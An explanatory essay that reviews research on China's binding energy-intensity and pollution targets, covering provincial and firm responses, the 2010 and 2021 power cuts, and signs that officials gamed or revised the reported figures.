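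Some of these changes are hard to separate from the target because they were ways of meeting it. If a governor closes a power station to reach his target, the closure is part of the target's effect. But the central government could have doubled the charge or hired inspectors without making the target binding. We cannot tell how much each change contributed by comparing the two plans.

### The satellite check

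Stoerk got around part of this problem by comparing provinces with one another. Their targets ranged from no cut at all to more than 25%, so if the targets mattered, emissions should have fallen further where the targets were tighter. In simplified form, the calculation is

yₚₜ = β·(Targetₚ × Afterₜ) + αₚ + γₜ + uₚₜ.

Here yₚₜ is sulphur dioxide emissions in province p at time t, Targetₚ is the cut the province had to make, and Afterₜ is 0 before 2006 and 1 from then on. The term αₚ removes lasting differences between provinces, γₜ removes anything that affected all of them equally, and uₚₜ is the remainder. The coefficient β is the extra change in emissions that goes with a tighter target. Suppose one province must cut by 20% and another by 5%, and their emissions fall by 15% and 5%. This method, called difference-in-differences, attributes the 10-point gap to the difference in targets and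 sets aside the 5% fall that both provinces shared.

In the official figures, a target one standard deviation tighter (roughly the typical distance of a province's target from the average) was associated with 5.8% lower emissions. The effect in the satellite data was larger, at about 11%, but noisier. Stoerk could distinguish it from zero only around polluted cities, where there was more gas to detect. The 11% is the difference between provinces with tighter and looser targets, not the national fall in emissions.

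In the satellite data, provinces with tighter targets began to cut emissions more than other provinces only in 2008. Until then, provinces had calculated their own emissions by multiplying the coal they burned by an assumed sulphur content. In 2007 the State Council decided to take over this job. By May 2008 the largest polluters had automatic monitors that sent readings straight to the local environmental agency, and the new environment ministry controlled the reporting. During the first two years, provinces with tighter targets had responded mostly by talking more about air pollution. A target one standard deviation tighter was associated with 30% more statements about it in their political reports. Real cuts came later, mainly from closing small, inefficient power plants.

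The binding target may have worked only once Beijing could check the results, but there are other possible explanations. Closing a power station takes time, and by 2008 the deadline was closer. But Stoerk thinks provinces could have acted sooner, since they could buy cleaner coal almost at once. He also found no sign that targets had more effect where there were more enforcement officials, which suggests that better measurement mattered more than extra staff, though his data cover fewer than half of the officials.

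The design relies on satellite data that cover only one full year before the plan, so it is hard to check whether provinces had been following similar paths. The whole country was also under the new system, so the comparison can show the effect of a tighter target but not what would have happened if no target had been binding.

The cuts also cost more than necessary. Planners demanded the most from eastern coastal provinces, where removing sulphur dioxide is more expensive. Stoerk puts the average cost at $437 a tonne and estimates that letting provinces trade their obligations would have lowered it to $323.

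### Enforcement over a leader's term

*The Case of Sulfur Dioxide Control* examines whether city leaders kept enforcing pollution rules throughout their time in office. A leader who wants growth figures to improve each year has a reason to go easier on polluters as his term goes on. The chapter measures strictness by the share of sulphur dioxide that a city's industry removed before it reached the air. In cities with reduction targets of 15% or more under the 11th plan, this share fell by 0.28 with each year a leader spent in office under the 10th plan, after allowing for national trends. Under the 11th, it fell by only 0.05 a year.

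If that is right, the binding target made leaders behave more consistently from their first year to their last. But the evidence is thin. Of the 252 cities in the data, 237 had binding targets, which left too few without them for a useful comparison, so the author could only compare cities with their own past. The pattern disappears when the analysis includes all the cities with targets. A yearly fall of 0.28 is also surprisingly large for a share that averaged 0.36. The satellite data for the 11th plan show no clear trend over a leader's term. The author takes this as a sign of steady enforcement, but the data are probably too noisy to show a trend even if there was one.

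### Closing small plants

Power stations can fit scrubbers without cutting output, but no similar device lowers energy intensity, which had been rising by 3.8% a year between 2002 and 2005. One of the government's main ways of lowering it was to close old and small factories. Jin and colleagues list the capacity it meant to eliminate under the 11th plan, including 250 million tonnes of cement, 100 million tonnes of iron, 55 million tonnes of steel and 50 gigawatts of electricity. The government expected these closures to save 118 million tonnes of standard coal, more than the 100 million it wanted from the Top-1000 programme.

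County officials had to carry out much of this work with limited staff and powers. For *Local Energy Efficiency Policy Implementation in China*, Kostka and Hobbs (2012) interviewed 53 people, mostly officials and factory managers, in the coal province of Shanxi in June and July 2010. A county's Economic Commission usually had one or two people to oversee energy efficiency in all the county's factories, and they knew too little about each industry to judge the reports they received. They could cut off a factory's water and electricity, but the legal basis for doing so was weak. Mayors and Party secretaries had more power, but they also had to consider growth and employment.

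Officials made deals with firms, tying their own need to meet the target to something the firm's managers wanted. Kostka and Hobbs call this interest bundling. Managers of state-owned firms wanted promotion, and they knew that the former head of Taiyuan Iron and Steel had become deputy governor after raising efficiency there. Private owners cared more about profit, so officials could offer them better access to land and loans, or assure them that nobody would interrupt production. These promises mattered because the official subsidies were unreliable. In one municipality, about 250 projects improved industrial efficiency between 2007 and 2009, but only the 44 largest received subsidies, which covered 20% to 30% of the investment.

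Large firms sometimes wanted stricter rules. Shanxi let enterprises draft its efficiency standards for industries such as steel and magnesium. The manager of a big magnesium producer said he supported strict standards because they would force smaller competitors out of the market.

Officials also carried out unpopular policies as part of more popular or more urgent ones, which Kostka and Hobbs call policy bundling. Before the 2008 Beijing Olympics, they asked small factories to stop production for the sake of clean air. Many owners expected to restart afterwards but found that the energy rules prevented it. Closing small coal mines reduced fatal accidents and gave state-owned companies control of the coal. It also counted as saving energy in officials' evaluations, because large mines extract a greater share of the coal in the ground.

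These deals explain how a target could change behaviour where formal enforcement was weak, and they also affected what kind of change it produced. One county closed 30 small plants with 20 to 30 workers each, and an official there said the closures hardly affected the local economy. In another, 15 of 37 coke plants closed, but the larger producers added more capacity than the county had lost. If the new coke ovens used less energy per tonne, the switch could still help the county meet its intensity target. In a third county, a single new coal-fired power station had put the target out of reach. County leaders planned to close the station and other heavy energy users in rotation for several months at the end of 2010, which would let the county meet the target without closing any of them permanently. Some places outside Shanxi resorted to cutting off electricity in the plan's last months.

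Kostka and Hobbs did not measure how much energy any of this saved, and their evidence comes largely from officials describing their own work. Shanxi was also an easy place to make such deals, because it had large firms that stood to gain from the closure of many small ones. Officials in a county with one struggling factory had less to offer. In one such town, they let the factory stay open for the time being in return for a serious effort to use less energy.

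It is also unclear from national figures how much improvement there was. Jin and colleagues report that China's statistics bureau put the fall in carbon intensity over the 11th plan at 21%, while the International Energy Agency put it at 15.3%.

### Production that moved to affiliates

The Top-1000 programme is easier to assess because researchers have yearly data on individual firms. *Regulating Conglomerates* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compares the firms in the programme with other large energy users that the government did not regulate until the next plan. Both groups had followed similar trends before 2006. The method is the same as Stoerk's, with firms in place of provinces.

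The programme's stated aim was to make firms more efficient. Chen and colleagues learned from interviews with its principal architect, officials and companies that local governments found efficiency too difficult to monitor. Local governments instead limited each firm's energy use, based on its past use and the growth they expected in its industry. A firm could stay within that limit by wasting less energy or by making less steel.

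The firms produced less steel or other goods. Compared with the other group, their output fell by 10% to 23% and their energy use by 13% to 16%, depending on the version of the analysis. Their energy efficiency did not improve measurably. One of the more demanding versions ruled out a gain of more than 4%, while the government had hoped for 20%.

Much of the missing output reappeared elsewhere. Most of these firms belonged to conglomerates, and the programme did not cover their sister companies. Chen and colleagues used business registrations to find the affiliates that made similar products, and compared them with unrelated firms of similar size. The affiliates' output rose by about 12.7%. On average a regulated firm had 2.45 such affiliates, each 19.3% of its size, so the extra production came to

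2.45 × 19.3% × 12.7% ≈ 6.0%

of the regulated firm's output. The regulated firm's own output had fallen by 14.5% in the matching version of the analysis, so the conglomerate recovered about 41% of the loss. Affiliates in related industries that made different products did not grow, which makes it unlikely that large conglomerates were simply doing well at the time.

Competitors also took some of the business. The programme caused unregulated firms with no ties to the Top-1000 to increase their output by 7% to 8% on average. Some of these firms were in the comparison group for the Top-1000, so their growth made the programme's effect look larger than it was. For example, if regulated firms shrink by 14% and the comparison group grows by 6%, the gap between them is 20 points. To correct for this, Chen and colleagues built a model of the whole industry. The uncorrected results for regulated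 firms imply savings of roughly 100 million tonnes of standard coal a year. After allowing for growth at affiliates and competitors, the estimate falls to about 48 million.

That is still a great deal of coal. In the model, the programme's benefits outweighed the lost production if avoiding a tonne of carbon is worth more than $161. Setting limits for whole conglomerates instead of single firms would have saved 10% more energy at the same cost, and the ownership records needed to do this were already public.

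Binding energy targets may still have improved efficiency in China despite these results. Efficiency rose in both groups of firms during these years, and every province had a binding target, so comparing the groups can't detect an improvement the targets caused in both. Five years may also have been too short for gains to appear. One regulated firm began replacing old machinery in 2007 and saw no gains until 2011.

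Officials in Shanxi described production moving from small plants to large ones, whereas Chen and colleagues found it moving from the largest firms to smaller affiliates and competitors. Both may have happened, since Shanxi's own version of the programme covered many more firms and officials there were also closing small plants. But officials' accounts of a general shift towards large, efficient producers deserve some caution.

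### Upstream and downstream of a water monitor

A monitoring station on a river detects pollution from factories upstream of it but not downstream. A local leader whose promotion depends on the station's readings therefore has much more reason to clean up a paper mill two kilometres upstream than one two kilometres downstream. *Watering Down Environmental Regulation in China* (He, Wang and Zhang, 2020) used this difference to study how such leaders behave.

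They studied factories near 161 national stations between 2000 and 2007. The authorities had chosen the sites for hydrological reasons, such as the depth and speed of the river, before the readings had any political importance. Factories just upstream and just downstream of a station should therefore have been similar, and the available records suggest they were. In this comparison, which economists call a regression discontinuity design, any sudden difference at the station probably comes from how officials treated the two groups.

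Polluting firms just upstream of a monitoring station released 52% to 57% less organic pollution, measured as chemical oxygen demand, than those just downstream. They had about one more wastewater treatment system each and ran for about 200 fewer hours a year. They also produced at least 24% less from the same amount of labour, equipment and materials, mainly because treatment systems cost money and produce nothing to sell. Firms in non-polluting industries showed no such gap, and it disappeared beyond about five kilometres upstream, since pollution from further away has little effect on the station's reading.

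He and colleagues also found signs that officials' career incentives caused this. Party leaders of prefecture-level cities had little chance of promotion once they reached 57. The productivity gap was large where the leader was younger than 56, but small and statistically insignificant where he was older. Upstream firms also paid more in waste discharge fees than downstream firms, despite polluting less. The productivity gap was wider at automatic stations than at those where technicians took readings by hand, perhaps because officials who could influence a reading had less need to clean the water.

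This is strong evidence that when a measure affects local leaders' careers, they respond to the measure itself. It is weaker evidence on whether rivers became cleaner. The study compares firms upstream and downstream of a station, so it misses any improvement that both groups shared. Average water quality at the stations did improve between 2002 and 2007, by more than half a grade on a six-grade scale, but those are the readings that officials were trying to improve. He and colleagues estimate that cutting industrial water pollution cost China more than 800 billion yuan in lost output between 2000 and 2007. That estimate extrapolates from firms within a few kilometres of the stations to factories nationwide.

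*The Consequences of Spatially Differentiated Water Pollution Regulation in China*, a study of the Yangtze by Chen, Kahn and colleagues, found that uneven regulation had pushed polluting industry upstream, where its waste harms more of the people living along the river. Because the rules focused on chemical oxygen demand, local officials also had little reason to spend money on more harmful pollutants outside the target.

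It is less clear how much of this behaviour the "binding" label itself produced. The productivity gap at the water monitors was close to zero from 2000 to 2002 and opened in 2003, three years before the first binding targets. In 2003 the environmental authorities set water-quality targets for every national station and began publishing the readings systematically, and the central government began considering the readings in promotions. The gap was widest in 2006, when the 11th plan began, but the data end in 2007. Officials had evidently started protecting the readings during the 10th plan, when pollution targets were still formally non-binding.

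## The power cuts of 2010 and 2021

China began 2010, the last year of the 11th plan, having met most of its target of cutting energy intensity by 20% from 2005. Intensity had fallen by 14.38%, according to a State Council statement that the Greek energy site energia.gr reported in *China* (2010). To reach the target, China had to cut intensity by another 6.6% that year, after averaging about 3.8% a year until then.

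### How the target slipped

The government had responded to the global financial crisis with a stimulus of 4 trillion yuan, and much of the money went into construction, which needs steel and cement. The China Daily column *Power cuts call for energy efficiency* (2010) noted that the economy grew by 11.9% in the first quarter of 2010, while industrial electricity use grew by 28%. Some local governments had even lowered electricity prices for heavy users to raise their GDP figures. Energy intensity rose by 3.2% in that quarter, according to Lelyveld's *China Cuts to Save Energy*.

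The State Council met on 28 April, called the year "decisive" and told every level of government to catch up. Local governments and firms that had not closed their quota of outdated plants would get no new projects. In May Premier Wen Jiabao told officials in a national teleconference that the target would be very hard to reach but that the commitment stood, as Dialogue Earth's *Too much, too late* recounts. By the end of June the country had reversed most of the earlier rise in energy intensity. Intensity in the first half was still 0.09% higher than a year earlier (Liu 2010, *Refiners battle to boost diesel output*), although it was supposed to be falling.

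A statistical revision removed about a fifth of the task for 2010 without any additional energy savings. Officials raised their estimate of the fall through the end of 2009 from 14.4% to 15.6%, which reduced the cut needed in 2010 to 5.2%, the figure Zhengzhou Evening News (2010) gave that September.

In August the industry ministry ordered 2,087 steel, cement and other plants to close by the end of September, though Chinese media suspected that many on the list had gone out of business long before. The State Council also sent inspectors to 18 provinces. Wen said in September that China would meet the goal even if that meant giving up some growth.

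### Rationing spreads

Zhejiang and Jiangsu, two rich manufacturing provinces on the east coast, began cutting power to factories in the summer of 2010. Zhejiang's target was to reduce its energy intensity by 3.2% that year. By June it had managed 0.97%, while Jiangsu's energy intensity had risen by 0.08%, according to the National Bureau of Statistics' *Communiqué on Energy Consumption per Unit of GDP by Region* (2010). In the Jiangsu city of Changzhou, thousands of factories had to close for five days after every nine days of work, as energia.gr reported in *China's Energy Goals Prompt Scramble*. By November, factories in Wenzhou, in Zhejiang, had electricity for one day, then none for two to four days, according to UPI (2010).

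Other provinces followed. The Diplomat's *Saving Energy, China Style* reports that Anhui ordered more than 500 factories in eight cities to close, at least one of them with two days' notice. A steelworks in Liuzhou, Guangxi, stopped several production lines for a month and expected to lose 300,000 tonnes of output. In Hebei, the city of Tangshan gave 30 steel plants production quotas for the rest of the year and threatened to cut off power and water to any that exceeded them.

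Saving energy was probably only one of the motives. Andy Rothman, an analyst at the brokerage CLSA, pointed out that Beijing had long wanted to merge or close small steel mills, and that aluminium smelters had stayed open even though they usually consume more electricity. But many of the cuts applied regardless of how efficient a plant was. Zhengzhou Evening News complained that steel firms that had already paid for cleaner equipment lost power along with everyone else.

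### Anping County

Anping, a county in Hebei known for wire mesh, had orders to cut its energy intensity by 6.6% in 2010. By the end of June it had managed 0.9%, as Shanghai Daily reported in *Big power cuts ordered*. If the county produced the same amount in each half of the year, the average of the two halves had to be 6.6%, so the second half needed a cut of

2 × 6.6% − 0.9% = 12.3%.

At the end of August the county started cutting off electricity for 22 hours in every three days, from nine in the evening until seven the next evening. It rotated the cuts among districts and planned to continue until the end of the year. The cuts affected homes, shops, schools and factories. Food spoiled in refrigerators, and people could not flush their toilets because the water pumps had stopped. Farmers struggled to irrigate their fields, and wire factories paid penalties for late orders. Watts reported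 in *Chinese County Resorts to Blackouts in Pursuit of Energy Efficiency* that residents had advance notice to stock up on candles, and that the cuts reached at least two hospitals and one set of traffic lights. A doctor at the People's Hospital said it had been told to expect a cut from six in the morning until eight at night every four days, and later every two days.

An official in the county's planning bureau said the measures were meant to fulfil the premier's commitments. In early September the NDRC, the premier's own planning agency, rebuked Anping on its website, and the Hebei government ordered the county to restore power to all homes. On 9 September the county apologised. Its deputy head, Shi Yuehui, admitted that the plan had been simple-minded.

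Yang Ailun of Greenpeace China, quoted in the Associated Press report *China Blackouts Factories, Villages To Meet Energy Targets*, thought local governments were in effect blackmailing Beijing by threatening to pass the pressure on to ordinary people if it demanded the impossible. If Anping's leaders intended this, it did not work, because their superiors ended the household cuts but kept the target. The problem went beyond Anping, and Xie Zhenhua of the NDRC said in October that six or seven provinces had committed "wrongdoings" such as arbitrary outages.

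China had better ways to ration electricity. That winter, Hunan expected a real shortage. The Hunan Provincial Economic and Information Technology Commission's *关于下达湖南电网2010年迎峰度冬有序用电预案的通知* (2010) instructed cities to protect homes, farms, hospitals and schools, and to restrict heavy polluters and heavy energy users first. Cities were to begin by shifting demand away from peak hours and disconnect users only as a last resort. Hunan was trying to keep the grid running, so it could leave hospitals connected once it had reduced demand enough. Anping needed to lower an annual total, which counted a hospital's electricity the same as a factory's.

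### Why the deadline favours the switch

The cut that officials still need grows quickly as the year passes. Let c be the cut required for the year, a the cut achieved so far, and f the share of the year's output already produced. The rest of the year then needs a cut of

x = (c − f·a) / (1 − f).

For Anping, c is 6.6% and a is 0.9%. If output is spread evenly and the county makes no further progress, the required cut rises as follows:

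| Officials act at the end of | Cut needed in the remaining months |
|---|---|
| June | 12.3% |
| August | 18.0% |
| October | 35.1% |

Officials also have fewer ways to make the cut as those months pass. A factory may need years to choose, install and adjust a more efficient furnace, so a furnace ordered in September cannot affect that year's figures. Cutting off the power takes effect the same day and costs the county government little up front. It reduces output, but under the one-vote veto a mayor close to missing the target had reason to sacrifice some growth.

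Switching off the power can lower energy intensity without making anything more efficient. Suppose a steel mill uses 60,000 tonnes of coal a year and adds 200 million yuan to a county's GDP, while everything else in the county uses 40,000 tonnes and adds 800 million. The county's energy intensity is 1 tonne of coal per 10,000 yuan of GDP. If the mill stands idle in November and December, the county's coal use falls to 90,000 tonnes and its GDP to about 967 million yuan, so its energy intensity falls by 7%, to about 0.93. The mill still uses the same amount of coal for each tonne of steel, and the county's energy intensity returns to 1 when the mill works a full year again.

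This works because the mill uses more energy per yuan than the rest of the county. If officials shut everything down equally, energy use and GDP fall together and the ratio does not change. That was a problem for Anping, where wire mesh was almost the only industry. Cutting power to homes could still lower the ratio, because household electricity counts as energy use but adds little to GDP. If households account for a tenth of a county's energy, cutting them off for 22 hours out of every 72 could lower its energy intensity by up to 3% with almost no loss of output.

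It is not known whether Anping's officials reasoned this way. Dialogue Earth gives a simpler explanation, that the officials did not want to punish the big wire makers that provided the county's jobs and revenue, so they spread the cuts across everyone. The officials admitted to reporters that the county would miss its quota even with the blackouts.

The deadline also lets officials take credit for a shutdown and leave the consequences to their successors. When the factories restart in January, energy use rises again under a new plan. That plan measures its cuts from 2010, so a low figure for that year makes the next target harder to meet. A leader who expects to have moved on by then has little reason to worry about either problem.

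### Diesel

Factories that lost their electricity often bought generators to make their own. Han Hongmai, who managed a wire factory in Anping, bought one, and the Associated Press reported in *China's Diesel Shortage Brings Industry To A Halt* that thousands of other factories did too. Research by the refiner Sinopec showed that orders and sales of leading generator models rose by 200% between September and October.

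By November more than 2,000 private filling stations in southern China had closed for lack of diesel. A truck driver from Chongqing said a three-day trip had taken him five days because he had to stop six times for part of a tank. The generators contributed to the shortage, as did refinery closures for maintenance and higher demand from farmers and fishermen. Some analysts also accused the state oil companies of holding back diesel until the government raised retail prices.

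Diesel also counts as energy, so a factory that switched to a less efficient generator could raise the county's actual energy use. But the grid company meters electricity centrally, while inspectors would have to trace many separate diesel purchases. The switch may therefore have improved some counties' reported figures while increasing their actual energy use.

### What 2010 achieved, and the response

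Officially, energy intensity fell by 19.1% over the five years. The State Council described this as basically meeting the target, and every province except Xinjiang was credited with meeting its own. The revised figure for the first four years was 15.6%, which implies a cut of about 4.1% in 2010. Energy intensity had risen slightly in the first half of that year, so it must have fallen by roughly 8% in the second if output was similar in both halves.

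The fall is too large to have come mainly from better equipment installed in six months. Some of it probably came from closing old plants for good. It was also measured against the second half of 2009, when heavy industry was already booming, which made a reduction easier to achieve. It is impossible to tell from the national figures how much the temporary shutdowns contributed.

In its 2011 work plan for saving energy under the 12th plan, *“十二五”节能减排综合性工作方案*, the State Council ordered local governments to avoid repeating the "slack first, tight later" (*qian song hou jin*) pattern. It told assessors to combine annual targets with the five-year target and to track progress during each year, and it called for quarterly energy-intensity statistics for every region. If Beijing could spot a lagging province in April, the province would have time to find better ways to save energy than cutting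 power. This was a sensible response to the problem of 2010, but it also meant there were more dates on which officials could be behind target.

The next rush with good evidence came in December 2020, at the end of the 13th plan. Factories were busy with export orders and coal was short, but *China suffers worst power blackouts in a decade* also cites local governments' efforts to limit energy use and meet political targets as a cause. The pandemic had disrupted the final year of that plan, much as the stimulus had disrupted 2010. China cut energy intensity by 13.2% over the five years, short of its 15% target, according to S&P Global (2021).

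### Red, yellow and green

Since 2016 provinces had been subject to "dual control", which set both a limit on total energy use and a target for energy intensity. In 2021 the NDRC began publishing quarterly ratings of their progress. For energy intensity, red meant a rise, yellow meant a smaller fall than required, and green meant the province was on track. After the first quarter the NDRC told provinces with warnings to take "forceful measures", according to WKZO's *China warns two thirds of regions for missing energy targets* (2021).

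The National Development and Reform Commission's *Barometer of the achievement of dual control targets for energy consumption* (2021) rated 30 provinces on their results for the first half of the year. For energy intensity, nine were red, ten yellow and eleven green. For total energy use, eight were red, five yellow and seventeen green. Provinces rated red for energy intensity had to stop reviewing new high-energy, high-emission projects for the rest of the year in every prefecture where energy intensity had risen. Projects in national plans were exempt.

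| Province | Change in energy intensity, first half of 2010 | Energy intensity rating, first half of 2021 | Total energy rating, first half of 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qinghai | +7.53% | Red | Red |
| Ningxia | +7.20% | Red | Red |
| Guangxi | +3.57% | Red | Red |
| Jiangsu | +0.08% | Red | Red |
| Guangdong | −2.21% | Red | Red |
| Zhejiang | −0.97% | Yellow | Yellow |
| Liaoning | +0.32% | Yellow | Green |
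| Jilin | −5.55% | Green | Green |

Seven provinces had rising energy intensity in the first half of 2010, and six of them were rated red in 2021. Few of the same officials could still have been in charge by then, so the repetition probably has another cause. More likely, these provinces depend on industries that expand quickly when the economy recovers, and a governor cannot change that dependence between quarterly ratings.

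On 16 September the NDRC published a scheme that gave the energy targets more weight in officials' assessments. Within days, some of the provinces that had received warnings began rationing power and limiting production, as Dong and Feng (2021) describe in *China's “dual-control” implementation*. The pressure came from the annual targets and from being named in public. The five-year deadline, which had been close in 2010, was still years away because 2021 was the first year of the 14th plan.

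### Dear coal, cheap electricity

Meanwhile, a coal shortage was becoming a much larger problem. As the economy recovered from the pandemic, electricity use in the first half of 2021 was 15.8% higher than in the same period of 2019, according to Dialogue Earth's *Will recent power shortages slow China's progress to carbon neutrality?*. Most of that electricity came from coal, but China had closed 5,500 mines between 2016 and 2020 to reduce overcapacity. Meidan (2022) notes in *Policymaking and Energy Supply and Demand in China's Domestic Economy* that safety inspections, environmental rules and corruption investigations restricted the remaining mines.

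The market set the price of coal, but the government limited the price of electricity to 10% above a fixed benchmark. Suppose a power station sells electricity at a benchmark price of 0.40 yuan per kilowatt-hour and spends 0.25 yuan of that on coal. If the price of coal doubles, the station spends 0.50 yuan on coal but can charge no more than 0.44. It loses 0.06 yuan on every kilowatt-hour before paying wages, so it loses less money by generating less electricity. Coal futures did more than double between the first and third quarters of 2021, and many stations ran below capacity.

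By October 2021, more than 20 provinces were restricting electricity, according to the Oxford Institute for Energy Studies' *China's power crisis*. Outages in Jiangsu reached up to 20% of demand in the last two weeks of September, Wood Mackenzie reported in *China's power outages reflect coal's resurgence in 2021*. In the north-east, Liaoning and Jilin cut power to homes to keep the grid from collapsing.

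### How much the targets were to blame

Targets were the main cause of the 2010 power cuts. Meidan, an energy researcher at Oxford, lists that year's industrial cuts as an attempt to meet the targets, and local officials gave the same explanation at the time.

She mainly blames the 2021 cuts on the mismatch between coal and electricity prices and treats dual control as a contributing factor. Dong and Feng believe the coal shortfall was the main cause, but they also call the targets an important driver of the rationing. S&P Global describes the curbs as a trigger on top of fuel problems that had been building for months. E3G, a climate think tank, says in its commentary *Will China's power crunch shift its climate policy?* (2022) that most analysts came to agree that the new climate targets had not caused the crisis.

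The ratings support this view. Jilin was rated green on both measures but still had household blackouts, so its energy targets are unlikely to explain them. Guangdong and Jiangsu were rated red on both, so officials there had a strong reason to restrict factories to meet the targets. But these provinces were also short of electricity, and a factory manager without power could not easily tell whether the targets or the shortage was the cause.

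China had also had power shortages when no plan deadline was near. In May 2011, five months into a new plan, about 20 provinces rationed electricity because coal prices had risen and the government had capped tariffs, as Shanghai Daily reported in *Power shortage boosts diesel*. Nearly the same combination occurred in 2021, which suggests that serious cuts would have been likely that year even without dual control.

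The factory curbs may even have eased the shortage, because stopping a steel mill frees electricity for other users on the same grid. Yuan Jiahai, an energy economist at North China Electric Power University, argued that restrictions on energy-hungry industries were part of the solution and should not count as a power shortage. This is a fair point about the grid, but a factory that closes to improve a province's rating still loses its output and does not become more efficient.

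### Changes to prices and targets

The government's first response was to order mines to produce more coal and, from October 2021, to let market electricity prices move up to 20% above or below the benchmark. It removed the upper limit for energy-intensive industries. In the example above, the power station could now charge most customers up to 0.48 yuan, still less than the 0.50 it spent on coal, but it could charge a steel mill enough to make a profit.

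The September scheme had already loosened the limit on total energy use. Previously, a province that ran a new factory on wind power used up as much of its limit as one that ran it on coal. Under the scheme, a province that exceeded the higher of two renewable power targets could exclude whatever it used above the lower one. If the targets were 100 and 110 units, a province that used 115 could exclude 15, but one that used 108 could exclude nothing. The scheme also let the central government exempt projects it considered strategically important, which gave provinces a reason to lobby for that label. After the crisis, Beijing went further and took renewable energy out of the limit.

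In December 2021 the leadership agreed to move from dual control of energy to dual control of carbon. This change led to the carbon measures of April 2026. In his work report of March 2022, Premier Li Keqiang announced that the government would assess energy intensity over the whole 14th plan, with some flexibility, instead of insisting on each year's result.

Assessment over several years gives a province time to recover from a shock. The 14th plan called for a 13.5% national cut in energy intensity, or about 2.9% a year. If a province with that target has a 1% rise in the first year, it can still meet the target by cutting 3.8% in each of the other four. Under strict annual targets, it would have failed that December, or might have turned off the power to avoid failing.

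The longer period also lets officials put off difficult work, which the State Council had tried to stop in 2011. And averaging over five years helps little when a disruption comes at the end. The stimulus boom ran into the last year of the 11th plan, and the pandemic began in the last year of the 13th. Shi (2021), an energy economist in Sydney, recommended another remedy, a way to adjust targets when circumstances change. The NDRC had done this informally in 2008 for Jilin, Shanxi and Inner Mongolia. But if officials expect Beijing to relax a target whenever it becomes hard to reach, they have less reason to prepare for it.

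## Misreporting and the attempts to prevent it

All 30 provinces in the National Bureau of Statistics of China's *Indicators of Energy Consumption in the Eleventh Five-year Plan by Region* met their energy-intensity targets for 2006-2010. Ten passed by 0.1 percentage points or less, and 23 by less than 0.5. Yet national energy intensity fell by 19.1%, short of the 20% target. Ten of the rows are below, with the three targets that the NDRC lowered partway through the plan.

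| Province | Target | Reported cut | Margin (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beijing | 20% | 26.59% | 6.59 |
| Hubei | 20% | 21.67% | 1.67 |
| Shanxi | 22% (originally 25%) | 22.66% | 0.66 |
| Inner Mongolia | 22% (originally 25%) | 22.62% | 0.62 |
| Guangdong | 16% | 16.42% | 0.42 |
| Jilin | 22% (originally 30%) | 22.04% | 0.04 |
| Liaoning | 20% | 20.01% | 0.01 |
| Zhejiang | 20% | 20.01% | 0.01 |
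| Shanghai | 20% | 20.00% | 0.00 |
| Tibet | 12% | 12.00% | 0.00 |

Whether Shanghai cut its energy intensity by 20% depends on rounding. The city's published figures, 0.889 tonnes per 10,000 yuan in 2005 and 0.712 in 2010, give a cut of 19.91%. The true cut could have been 20.00%, but only if rounding lowered the 2005 figure and raised the 2010 figure, each by nearly the maximum possible amount.

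Jilin, Shanxi and Inner Mongolia passed only because their targets had come down. Jilin would have missed its original target by almost 8 points, and the other two by more than 2. Xinjiang is not among the 30, because the bureau assessed it separately. Jin and colleagues give its result as 8.91%, against a target of 20%.

### Why results pile up at the target

None of the 30 provinces finished slightly below its target, though some probably would have if they had all simply done what they could. Economists use the term "bunching" for results that pile up just on the passing side of a target. Officials can produce it honestly or dishonestly.

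An official who can follow the running total can keep factories idle until the province reaches its target and then let them restart. Going further would reduce the province's output, and superiors may respond to a good result by setting a tighter target next time, which economists call the ratchet effect. Beijing made the largest cut and still received a 17% target for 2011-2015, lower than Shanghai's 18%, but officials could not have known that in advance. Zhejiang, which finished at 20.01%, really had rationed electricity to its factories for months.

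Falsified figures cluster at or just above the target. If the target is 20%, an official whose true result is 19.4% gains a great deal by reporting 20.0%. Reporting 23% would gain him little more and might attract questions.

Some of the margins look too fine for real cuts alone. Officials can switch off a steel mill in December, but they don't know the year's GDP until after the year ends, so they would struggle to steer energy use per unit of GDP to within a hundredth of a percentage point of the target. Qinghai met its five-year target by 0.04 percentage points, even though its energy intensity had risen steeply in the first half of 2010. Either drastic cuts in the second half or revised figures for earlier years could explain that.

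Provinces could also meet their targets without misreporting. Jin and colleagues cite research which found that most provinces met them mainly because the economy grew much faster than planners had expected, while energy use grew more slowly than output.

### How every province can pass while the country fails

National energy intensity is an average of the provincial figures, weighted by each province's share of GDP. Suppose province A produces three quarters of the country's output and uses 0.8 tonnes of coal per 10,000 yuan, while province B produces the rest and uses 2.4. The national figure is 1.2. Both provinces then cut their energy intensity by exactly 20%, to 0.64 and 1.92, but B grows a little faster and its share of output rises from 25% to 26%. The national figure becomes

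0.74 × 0.64 + 0.26 × 1.92 ≈ 0.973,

which is a cut of only 18.9%. Both provinces have passed and the country has failed, although nobody has altered a number.

This may have contributed to the gap in 2010. Zhang, Shi and colleagues report in *Have China's provinces achieved their targets of energy intensity reduction?* that energy use in Inner Mongolia rose by 74% over the plan. Since its energy intensity fell by 22.62%, its output must have more than doubled. By the same calculation, output grew by 72% in Beijing, which uses about a third as much energy per yuan as Inner Mongolia. But Shanxi, another coal region, grew no faster than Beijing, so the effect may have been small. Some provinces, including Guangdong with its huge economy, had lower targets, which also reduced the total.

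The provinces' GDP figures also added up to more than national GDP, by 11% in 2012, 10.8% in 2013 and 7.5% in 2014, according to Zhang and colleagues. Overstating GDP helps a province meet its energy intensity target only if the exaggeration grows, because a constant one lowers reported intensity by the same proportion in the first year and the last. A province that overstates its GDP by 3% in 2005 and by 8% in 2010 gets an extra cut in energy intensity of almost 5% on paper.

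Jin and colleagues, drawing on earlier research, attribute the national shortfall to revisions of the GDP and energy figures for 2005. They also point out that the government has never said what national cut the provincial targets would add up to.

### Revising the starting point

To show a larger cut in 2010, a province could raise its energy figure for 2005. Suppose its energy intensity fell from 1.00 to 0.82, which misses a 20% target. If its statisticians raise the 2005 figure by 3%, the cut becomes

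1 − 0.82/1.03 ≈ 20.4%,

and the province passes. No factory has to close, and an inspector who visits in 2010 will find nothing wrong.

Statisticians had a good reason to revise the old figures, because the 2008 Economic Census covered small businesses that earlier surveys had missed, many of which burned coal. The national bureau also revised its own figures, raising the 2007 cut in energy intensity from 3.66% to 5.04%, according to Energia.gr's *China Revises 2006-2009 Energy Intensity Reduction Levels*. In *利用普查数据修正历史数据的方法研究*, a paper on how to make such revisions, the bureau official Shi Faqi advised statisticians not to change the trend of a series arbitrarily, and normally to revise only the years between two censuses. The previous economic census was in 2004, so they could revise the 2005 figures under this rule.

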